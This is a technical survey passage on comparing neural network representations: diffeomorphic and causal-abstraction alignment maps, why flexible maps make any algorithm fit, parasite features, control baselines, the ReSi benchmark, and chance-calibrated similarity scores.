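Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, propose the *Bijection Hypothesis*, under which two models are perfectly similar if and only if a diffeomorphism relates their representation spaces. They studied 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds and averaged each sentence's token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers.

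Their map, BERT-INN, is a stack of invertible layers. Each layer splits a vector into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone, and rescales and shifts $b$ by amounts that depend on $a$:

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b \odot e^{s(a)} + t(a).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks. Since the layer leaves $a$ unchanged, we can compute $s(a)$ and $t(a)$ again and undo the layer, even if $s$ and $t$ are not invertible. When $s$ is zero, the layer is a slide like the ones that matched four arbitrary codes in the plane. A large enough stack of these layers, with the two parts swapping roles, could therefore fit a meaningless match too.

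They fitted each map to sentences from three collections and measured the distance between mapped and actual vectors on test sentences, averaging over eight pairs of models. In an *injection* test on models fine-tuned for each collection's task, they also replaced the second model's last-layer vectors with vectors mapped from the first and measured the second model's accuracy.

| Map | Distance: MNLI | Distance: SST-2 | Distance: MRPC | Accuracy: MNLI | Accuracy: SST-2 | Accuracy: MRPC |
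|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 37% | 54% | 46% |
| Weighted CCA | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.039 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Invertible network | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 76% | 74% | 86% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 30% | 64% | 54% |

The invertible network beat every linear method on both tests, and random labels scored only 34%, 50% and 53%. But the linear results look too weak. Linear regression finds the linear map with the smallest squared distance on its training sentences, so another linear method should not beat it there. Yet weighted CCA had a training distance of 0.055 on MNLI, against 0.100 for regression. The vectors were probably processed differently for the two methods.

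The injection results don't show that a nonlinear map is necessary either. Suppose the two models end in linear classifiers with scores $W_1x$ and $W_2y$, as is usual. If the rows of $W_2$ are independent, some matrix $B$ satisfies $W_2B = W_1$, and mapping $x$ to $Bx$ makes the second classifier reproduce the first one's scores exactly. So a good linear map exists, but fitting by distance didn't find it. The unrestricted network had the smallest distances but poor accuracy, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a map preserves the information the classifier uses.

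Ren and colleagues also tested whether they could recover a known transformation, which they created by passing BERT's vectors through an invertible network with random weights. BERT-INN reached a distance of 0.006, while the best linear method reached 0.140. This shows that training can find such a map, but BERT-INN had an advantage because the target came from the same family of maps.

They did not try to match BERT to an untrained copy, or to match vectors after shuffling the sentences. Matching an untrained copy would have shown how much of the match comes from both models receiving the same words. Shuffling would have shown how small the distance gets when a map can do no better than predict an average vector, and without that baseline it is hard to say whether 0.046 is small.

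Across all 25 copies, the distance was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in the last six. Fine-tuning raised the maximum to about 0.12. Under the Bijection Hypothesis, every layer would be perfectly similar on any finite sample of distinct vectors, by Michor and Vizman's theorem. The distances measure how well a network of a certain size could learn a map when trained on a limited number of sentences. They also depend on the scale of each layer's activations, which may vary with depth.

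### Causal abstraction

A learned map can also link a network to an algorithm it might be following. In *causal abstraction*, the algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose the input is four objects, and the task is to say whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. One algorithm computes $L$, whether the first two match, and $R$, whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if $L = R$. For the *base* input (A, A, B, C), $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "no". For the *source* input (D, E, F, F), $L$ is false. If we copy the source's $L$ into the base computation, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes".

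To make the same change in a network, we need to know where it stores $L$. An alignment map $\varphi$ is here a bijection that turns a layer's activation vector into an equally long list of latent numbers. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to $L$, some to $R$ and leaves the rest unassigned. An *interchange intervention* then has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and apply $\varphi$ to both activation vectors.
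2. Replace the base's numbers for $L$ with the source's.
3. Apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to get an activation vector.
4. Run the remaining layers on that vector.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of interventions on test inputs after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which trains $\varphi$ by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. They restricted $\varphi$ to rotations and reflections, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map could miss it.

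### Why every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that removing this restriction makes causal abstraction vacuous. They make five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. Every layer is injective on the inputs.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the later layers choose it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
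5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions only copy values that real inputs can produce. The proof constructs a suitable $\varphi$ for each layer.

The network reaches only countably many activation vectors, so $\varphi$ can map each one to a list of numbers, each of which identifies the original vector. Each number therefore also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

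An intervention combines numbers from two inputs. Suppose the number assigned to $L$ identifies input 17 and the other numbers identify input 42. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we are free to choose where $\varphi^{-1}$ sends it. We look up the value of $L$ for input 17 and of $R$ for input 42, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer.

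There are always enough unused vectors. The later layers are continuous, so if one vector produces an answer without a tie, every vector in a small ball around it produces the same answer. The ball contains uncountably many vectors, and only countably many combinations have to be assigned vectors.

The alignment map therefore contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The map in this proof may be discontinuous, but requiring smoothness would not rule out such a lookup table when there are finitely many inputs, because Michor and Vizman's theorem guarantees a smooth map that also works.

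### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can discover such maps by comparing three kinds of map. The *identity map* leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable must correspond to particular neurons. The *orthogonal map* allows rotations and reflections. The *reversible residual network* is nonlinear, has an easily computed inverse, and can be made deeper or wider.

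They first used the task with four objects and a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With orthogonal maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes $L$ and $R$ and for one that stores only $L$. This could suggest that the network computes these variables early and then discards them. With the nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network stores the variables.

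A third algorithm copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in one step. All three maps scored about 50% on it. Further experiments suggested that the layers do retain the first object's identity and that the flexible map was too small to use it. The failure therefore reflects the map's size more than the network's algorithm, and does not show that a flexible map rejects a wrong algorithm.

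They then used networks with random, untrained weights. With the most complex map, the best of five runs reached over 80% IIA on the algorithm with both variables.

The results were stronger for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. The nonlinear map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. Its accuracy on these was lower than on their untrained versions.

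The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the networks don't solve the task. When nothing is swapped, $\varphi^{-1}$ undoes $\varphi$, so the untrained model gives its usual wrong answer. But after a swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ can send the new combination to a vector that produces the right name. Interpreting a high IIA therefore also requires knowing the network's accuracy without interventions.

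### Learning, simplicity and new inputs

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. Its lookup table requires perfect knowledge of the network and every possible intervention, and Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained and tested a learned map on different names, it failed on the new ones. This suggests a stricter test, in which the training and test inputs differ in ways that matter to the algorithm. The test is useful only if a map passes it on a network known to use the algorithm, because otherwise failure could mean that the map had too few names to learn from.

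The maps did succeed on test sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, but Sutter and colleagues do not explain why. One plausible explanation is that an untrained transformer turns similar sentences into related vectors, so a flexible map can learn to recognise the order of names from those vectors, much as it could from the sentences themselves. Success on new sentences would then rule out memorising each sentence, but not the possibility that the map itself carries out the algorithm.

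Another reply is that simpler maps are enough for trained networks. The 410M model began to solve the task at around 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The orthogonal map approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed the model's own more closely. If the map created the match by itself in every case, it is hard to see why training the model would make a simpler map sufficient.

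This is good evidence that training changes something relevant, but not that the model has learned this particular algorithm. Training could make the order of names easier to extract, or make it easier to push the model towards one name or the other, without connecting the two. Sutter and colleagues say the pattern intuitively favours linear encoding, but they can't justify this formally. They also report that the orthogonal map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even that map may partly learn the task.

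### Spurious pathways with linear maps

Several of the same researchers later showed that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join two unrelated directions in activation space, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that controls the output. Joining them makes the property appear to control the output.

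For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is −1 if a sentence's subject is "man" and 1 if it is "woman", but later layers ignore it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the neuron is positive and singular if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so the second neuron is −1 for both. We want to make the model appear to use the false rule "masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones".

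Call the neurons $a$ and $b$, and define the latent numbers

$$u = a, \qquad v = b - a.$$

This map is linear and invertible, since $a = u$ and $b = v + u$. If we assign $u$ to the false rule's gender variable and swap it between sentences, we get:

| Base | Source | $(u, v)$ after the swap | $(a, b)$ after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | plural |
| woman | man | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | singular |

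Both results match the false rule, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Changing $u$ while keeping $v$ fixed changes the values of both neurons, so a difference in the first neuron becomes a change in the second.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. The proof requires a direction that separates the two groups of inputs and a direction that controls the output. The groups must also be compact enough and far enough apart that a swap between groups crosses the output's threshold but a swap within a group does not.

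In their theorem, they claim agreement for every pair of inputs, which also requires the network to follow the algorithm when nothing is swapped. Their addition task meets this condition, but their false agreement rule doesn't. If the source and base are the same sentence about a woman, the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular, while the false rule predicts a plural.

Rotations are less flexible than general linear maps. In the example, a swap under a rotation can move $b$ by at most half the gap between the two subjects' values of $a$. That gap is 2, so a swap can raise $b$ only from −1 to 0, which is on the boundary. If the first neuron took the values −1.5 and 1.5 instead, a rotation could raise $b$ to 0.5 and make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

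In the experiments, after the activations were rotated, applying an invertible linear map to just two of the resulting numbers was enough to align Pythia-1B with the false rule about gender and verbs.

They also studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, where the proposed variable is plausible. The variable records whether the last digits add up to 10 or more, which requires carrying a one. If we copy "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable, but the slightly larger family of maps could.

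Three checks suggest that the alignment was spurious:

- **Directions.** The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, one direction could do both jobs.
- **Removal.** Deleting the two-dimensional subspace reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this is not conclusive.
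- **Other effects.** They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version reached at least 96.6% IIA.

The last check is the most persuasive because it shows that a high score for 10 isn't special. But it doesn't prove that the model has no carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the model might store one nonlinearly.

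They also define a parasite feature as one that joins "causally independent" directions, but they don't fully define independence. Perpendicular directions suggest independence, but later layers could still combine them. Parasite features are therefore hard to identify unless we already know that the proposed rule is false. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions that use directions later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false.

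### Baselines and limits on complexity

Researchers faced the same problem with probes and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled on a solution. Several remedies can still help, though they depend on different choices.

The simplest check is to run the same search on an untrained network, which the trained network should at least outscore. If both reach 100%, as they did with the eight-layer map, we can't learn anything about training from the score. But the comparison depends on the chosen map, and it doesn't protect against parasite features. Training may create both directions that a parasite feature needs, and then a spurious linear match would also score higher in the trained network than in the untrained one.

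*Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang developed for probes, compare the result with a deliberately arbitrary target. One such target changes the answer by 7 whenever a sum has a carry. If the map succeeds equally well on it, the original score isn't evidence for the proposed algorithm. Control tasks address spurious pathways more directly than a comparison with an untrained network does. However, the control should be about as hard as the real target, and there is no general way to ensure this. A gap of 20 points could mean that the network uses the algorithm or that the control was harder to fit.

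A researcher can also plot accuracy against the map's complexity instead of choosing one map. If one network reaches every level of accuracy with a simpler map, the conclusion doesn't depend on a cut-off. But the curves may cross, and which map is simpler can depend on how we measure complexity. A wide one-layer map has fewer layers than a narrow eight-layer map, but it may have more weights.

*Description length* appears to avoid this choice by measuring everything in bits. Voita and Titov used it for probes. We add the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its errors, and prefer the smaller total. Suppose a linear map takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a nonlinear map takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. With $N$ examples, the totals are

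$$1{,}000 + 0.5N \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000 + 0.1N.$$

The linear map is better for fewer than 22,500 examples, and the nonlinear map is better for more. The choice therefore depends on how much data the researcher collected and on the code used to describe the maps, even though the network is the same. It is more useful to compare the total number of bits with the total for learning the same algorithm directly from the inputs. If using the network's activations doesn't reduce the total, the map probably computes the algorithm itself. If it does reduce the total, the network has made the algorithm easier to learn, but that doesn't show that the network follows it.

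Another option is to allow only maps that stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $K$. Setting $K = 1$ allows only rigid maps. Any two tables of $n$ distinct vectors can be matched if $K$ is large enough, so the equivalence becomes vacuous again as $K$ grows. The smallest $K$ that achieves a match is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but no value above 1 is an obvious cutoff for a meaningful match.

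Even a strict limit may allow parasite features. The map in the gender example stretches some distances by a modest factor of 1.62 and shrinks others by the same factor. A rotation already takes the second neuron to the boundary, so a map with $K$ only slightly above 1 could move it across.

None of these remedies gives a cut-off that follows from the data alone. Untrained networks and control tasks come closest, because they show how high a score the same search can reach when there is no real match to find. They work best when combined with simple maps and new kinds of input, since each rules out a different explanation of a high score.

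### One map for every step

We can also restrict how a map is used rather than how complex it is. Causal abstraction allows a separate bijection at each layer. But a recurrent network applies the same function at every step, so we can require a single map that works for all of them.

Suppose $f$ updates the state of one network and $g$ updates the state of another. The two are *topologically conjugate* if one homeomorphism $h$ satisfies

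$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) \quad\text{for every state } x.$$

It must make no difference whether we update a state and then translate it, or translate it and then update it.

A small example shows how much this requires. Suppose each network has three states. In the first, $f$ sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. In the second, $g$ swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 3 alone. If we may use a different bijection $h_t$ at each step, we can start with any $h_0$ and set

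$$h_{t+1} = g \circ h_t \circ f^{-1}.$$

This gives $h_{t+1}(f(x)) = g(h_t(x))$ at every step, so the two networks match. The same construction works for any two invertible updates.

With a single $h$, the match is impossible. Some state $x$ must satisfy $h(x) = 3$. Since $g$ maps 3 to itself, $h(f(x)) = g(3) = 3 = h(x)$, so $f(x) = x$. But $f$ moves every state. This argument doesn't use continuity, so the condition rules out the match even if $h$ can be any bijection.

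Applying the condition repeatedly gives $h(f^n(x)) = g^n(h(x))$ for any number of steps. So $h$ must map fixed states, which never change, to fixed states, and cycles to cycles of the same length. Because $h$ is continuous, it must also map states that settle towards a fixed state to states that settle towards its partner. A network that remembers one of four items by settling into one of four stable states can't be conjugate to a network with only three stable states. If the networks also receive inputs, the same $h$ must work for every input.

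Conjugacy still ignores a lot of geometry. Suppose one network halves its state at each step, so $f(x) = x/2$, and another divides its state by 8, so $g(x) = x/8$. The homeomorphism $h(x) = x^3$ relates them, because

$$h(f(x)) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^3 = \frac{x^3}{8} = g(h(x)).$$

Both states decay to zero, but one takes three times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. A researcher studying how quickly a network forgets would want to distinguish them.

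Requiring $h$ to be a diffeomorphism preserves these rates. Differentiating the condition at the fixed state $x = 0$, where $h(0) = 0$, gives $h'(0)f'(0) = g'(0)h'(0)$. A diffeomorphism has $h'(0) \neq 0$, so $f'(0) = g'(0)$. The requirement excludes $h(x) = x^3$, whose slope at zero is zero. A smooth conjugacy can still change the distances between states, including the distance between two memories.

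The condition also becomes weak if the networks only hold their states, because then $f(x) = x$ and $g(y) = y$, and every homeomorphism satisfies it. Two networks that store an angle on a closed loop would be conjugate during the delay even if one arranged the angles in a circle and the other along a long, uneven curve.

Finally, the condition must hold for every state, and not only for the ones a researcher has recorded. Suppose two networks with at least two neurons each produce the sequences $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_n$, and neither sequence repeats a state. By Michor and Vizman's theorem, some diffeomorphism sends each $x_t$ to $y_t$. It satisfies the condition at every recorded step, since

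$$h(f(x_t)) = h(x_{t+1}) = y_{t+1} = g(y_t) = g(h(x_t)).$$

A flexible map fitted to one recording can therefore create a conjugacy, just as an alignment map can create an algorithm. To test whether the conjugacy is real, a researcher needs to check the map on new starting states or find each network's fixed states and cycles directly.

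## Which measures recover differences known in advance

Researchers can test a similarity measure by building pairs of representations whose similarity they already know and checking whether the measure ranks the pairs correctly. For example, if networks A and B were trained the same way and network C was trained on wrong labels, A and B should score as more similar to each other than either is to C. The most useful tests apply several families of measures to the same pairs, since a good result means little if every other measure would have achieved it too.

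### Matching layers across seeds

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another that a measure rated most similar, and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so random guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

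| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA and two variants (five scores) | 1.4% to 15.1% |

CCA scored 1.4%, much worse than guessing, so it must have systematically given a wrong layer a higher score than the right one. This is probably because the layers had different widths. If two layers are unrelated, their average squared canonical correlation over $n$ images is about $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of neurons in the wider layer. The first layers had 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons, and there were 50,000 training images. By chance alone, a later layer with 8,192 neurons would therefore score about 0.33 against an early layer but only 0.16 against its true counterpart. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so having many minor directions affects it less.

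The results for transformers fit this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models whose 12 sublayers all had the same width, recording activations at four points in each sublayer. Every measure's accuracy was far above the 8% expected from guessing. CCA, scored by its squared correlations, beat linear CKA at three of the four points, with 95.2% accuracy against 73.6% at one of them. The large gap on convolutional networks therefore doesn't show which linear maps a measure should ignore in general.

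### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison with *ReSi*, a benchmark of six tests. They evaluated 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures classify images, three classify text, and four are *graph neural networks*, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another.

| Test | Representations compared | What the measure should do |
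|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten networks that differ only in their seeds | Give lower similarity when accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | The same ten networks | Give lower similarity when predictions differ more |
| Label randomisation | Networks trained with different shares of random labels | Rate networks with the same share as more similar |
| Shortcuts | Networks trained with an artificial clue to the label, reliable to different degrees | Rate networks with equally reliable clues as more similar |
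| Augmentation | Networks trained on data altered to different degrees | Rate networks with the same degree of alteration as more similar |
| Layer order | Layers of one network | Rate nearby layers as more similar than distant ones |

The first two tests use the networks' behaviour as the ground truth, and the other four use differences the researchers built in. Klabunde and colleagues ranked all 24 measures for each combination of test, dataset and architecture. The table below orders some of them by median rank within each domain.

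| Measure | Family | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Rotation-invariant | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation-invariant | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation-invariant | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity | Neighbours | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Second-order cosine | Neighbours | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| RTD | Topology | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| IMD | Topology | 17 | 21 | 17 |
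| Linear regression | Linear | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| SVCCA | CCA variant | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | CCA variant | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Permutation Procrustes | Neuron matching | 16 | 10 | 18 |

No family of measures ranked first in every domain. Neighbour-based measures ranked first on graphs and images but in the middle on text. RTD did well on graphs and badly on text. IMD, which does not use the correspondence between inputs, did poorly throughout. The CCA variants and the measure that allows only reordering of neurons mostly ranked in the lower half. This gives some support to measures between these two extremes that ignore rotation but not linear stretching.

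Klabunde and colleagues emphasise that no measure stands out across all three domains. But distance correlation was the most consistent measure in the benchmark, ranking second or third in each domain. It computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs within each network, centres the two tables of distances and correlates them. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotation, shifts and uniform scaling.

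A measure that ranks high overall can still do poorly on a particular test. For one graph network, RTD separated the augmentation groups perfectly, scoring 1.00 against 0.75 for CKA. But on the layers of BERT, RTD's rank correlation with the distance between layers was only 0.39, against 0.96 for CKA. In the three examples the paper reports in full, no measure's correlation with accuracy differences exceeded 0.42.

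Preprocessing could matter as much as the choice of family. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each table to the same overall size. For BERT with randomised labels, scaling reduced the score from 0.86 to 0.49. For output differences in a graph network, it raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.63. Overall scale is one of the few things most researchers agree to ignore, but it carried useful information in the BERT test.

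A measure can also pass a test without comparing what the networks represent. *Concentricity* describes how tightly a network's activation vectors gather around their average direction. The difference in concentricity between two BERT models scored 0.96 on label randomisation, compared with 0.59 for CKA. But concentricity is a single number for each network, so it stays the same if we shuffle the inputs. It detects a side effect of training on random labels, and would not distinguish two networks that arrange their inputs differently but equally tightly.

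ReSi leaves some disputes between the positions unresolved. It includes no measure based on distances along the manifold and no learned nonlinear map. Apart from the layer-order test, it compares only final hidden layers, where linear measures have their strongest theoretical support.

### Comparing scores with shuffled pairings

A CKA score of 0.3 may be high or low, depending on what unrelated representations would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each input has the wrong partner, and recomputing the score at least 200 times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and define the *calibrated score* as

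$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

Chance affects local and global measures differently. If each of 1,024 inputs has ten nearest neighbours in each network, shuffled tables share on average $10/1{,}023$, or about 1% of them, however wide the layers are. For linear CKA, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average shuffled score as

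$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two representations. With 50 and 200 effective dimensions and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10. Wider layers often have more effective dimensions, so their CKA can rise without any increase in real similarity.

Kornblith and colleagues reported that CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as they widened the layers, and concluded that wider networks learn more similar representations. Part of that rise could be a chance effect, because Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows even when the true similarity stays the same.

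Depth causes a similar problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances at a high score, and two 24-layer models give 576. Gröger and colleagues therefore also take the highest score from each shuffle and calibrate the reported score against these maxima.

### Does local agreement survive better?

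Gröger and colleagues used this to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis on 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration. (They computed the Procrustes figures on a subset of 48 pairs.)

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
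| Shared neighbours, 10 per input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 per input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in local agreement survived much better than the trend in global agreement. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on a global arrangement. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both local and global measures, but the evidence that global agreement grows with model ability weakened.

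Shi and colleagues argue that even this weakening may come from how the calibration treats the highest score. The threshold can come from the layers with the highest chance score, even when other layers match best. Suppose a pair of small models has a highest score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of larger models has 0.40 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.08, so the larger models now score lower. This could happen even if the larger models' best match is between layers that would score only 0.10 by chance.

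They tested the idea on four families of language models. Calibrating the highest CKA changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in another, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in a third. When they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, either the middle or the last, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

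Their evidence has limits too. Two of the families had only three model sizes each. In the family with the largest reversal, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. The two papers also disagree about a version of CKA that is already corrected for chance. Calibration barely changed its trend in Shi and colleagues' results, as we would expect, but reduced it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' results. The two groups measured the trends differently, which may explain the gap.

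The local trend can also depend on how the activations are normalised. Shi and colleagues subtracted the average shuffled score and found that, for one family, a different normalisation changed the trend in shared neighbours at middle depth from 0.84 to −0.92. The CKA trend also reversed. Neighbour scores depend on the number of inputs too. With ten neighbours per input, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance overlap fell even faster, so the first score is about twice the chance level and the second about 14 times. In a larger sample, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale.

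Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on neighbours but not on local distances. Their evidence is that a nonlinear CKA, in which similarity falls off very quickly with distance, often scored no better than chance. This test may be too insensitive to support the claim. If activation vectors have length 1, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 get a kernel similarity of only $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, under their narrowest setting. Almost every pair then counts as completely different in both models, so CKA has little to compare.

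Shi and colleagues examined distances more directly by trying to predict one model's squared distances from the other's. If two models differed only by a distortion that preserved the order of all distances, a flexible increasing curve should predict much better than a straight line. At the median, the curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line. The models therefore differ in how they arrange inputs relative to each other, not just in how they scale distances.

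They also measured how much the spanning-tree score used by You and colleagues adds to a comparison of neighbours. For the median pair of models, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance for nearly every pair, but the analysis did not establish a trend with model size. The spanning trees therefore give only weak evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods.

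### Every ground truth favours some measures

Each of these tests assumes an answer to the question it is supposed to settle, which is what differences a measure should detect. The 2019 test assumes that two seeds produce the same representation at the same depth, so it favors measures that ignore whatever varies between seeds. The first two ReSi tests also compare networks that differ only in their seeds, but favor measures that detect differences between them. The layer-order test assumes that each layer changes the representation. A researcher who cares only about which inputs a network maps to the same representation would say that injective layers do not differ, so a measure should give them all the same score.

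Changing the ground truth can reverse the ranking from the 2019 test. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders. With enough data, different runs learn nearly the same overall function but can stretch the hidden layer differently. Under gradient descent without a penalty on large weights, CKA, scaled distances and neighbours matched none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size. A comparison that ignores differences due to invertible linear maps, as CCA does, matched them reliably from 4,096 training examples onwards. If "same" means computing the same function, the linearly invariant measure was right. With a penalty on large weights, all four comparisons matched the runs reliably, so the result also depends on how the networks were trained.

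A measure arguably deserves more trust if it succeeds on tests with different assumptions, and distance correlation comes closest to this in ReSi. But an average over tests depends on which tests the benchmark includes, and ReSi has four based on built-in differences and two based on behaviour. A researcher who cares about behaviour might reasonably weight them differently. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns, so two networks with identical behaviour might still use different internal processes.

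Negative controls need weaker assumptions. Shuffling the pairing between two networks' responses assumes only that it matters which input produced which vector. That is enough to reject measures that still give a perfect score after shuffling, such as one invariant to every diffeomorphism in two or more dimensions, or CCA when there are too many neurons for the number of inputs. When there are plenty of inputs and the networks are related, shuffling doesn't help us choose between CKA and CCA, because both score well above their shuffled levels.

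Untrained networks control for similarity that doesn't come from training. If two untrained layers simply copy the image they receive, they match perfectly, and calibration leaves their score at 1 because shuffling destroys a real correspondence between the inputs. A high calibrated score therefore doesn't show that training created the similarity. Gröger and colleagues report calibrated CKA scores of zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but this can't hold for all random networks. A wide enough random linear layer nearly preserves the inner products between its inputs, so two such layers should agree.

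Researchers therefore need both controls. Kornblith and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. CKA between trained and untrained networks was much lower, so the shared images alone did not explain the match. The earlier control with untrained networks showed that a flexible alignment map could succeed even when the network had no training.

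### A test with graded distortion

A more direct test would start with one representation and distort it in small steps by a known diffeomorphism. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square, with coordinates $p_1$ and $p_2$ between −1 and 1, and a layer represents them as a flat sheet. We can stretch the sheet along $p_2$, or roll it around a cylinder without stretching it. The table gives the scores each distorted sheet should receive when compared with the original. The neighbour scores are approximate and assume dense samples away from the edges.

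| Distortion | Linear CKA | Average canonical correlation | Shared neighbours | MSA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched to 2 times its length | 0.86 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Stretched to 4 times its length | 0.75 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Rolled through half a turn | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 | 0 |
| Rolled through almost a full turn | 0.76 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |

CKA gives almost the same score to a fourfold stretch as to rolling a sheet nearly into a closed tube. CCA detects only the rolling, while MSA and shared neighbours detect only the stretching. These scores follow from the measures' definitions, so they show which changes each measure ignores, but can't establish which changes it should ignore.

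To address that question, the test also needs to vary the computation in a way that changes the layer's own activations. Suppose instead that we distort a layer and then either add the inverse map at the start of the next layer, which preserves the network's outputs, or leave the next layer alone, which changes them. The distorted layer has the same activations in both cases, so any measure computed only from those activations must give both the same score.

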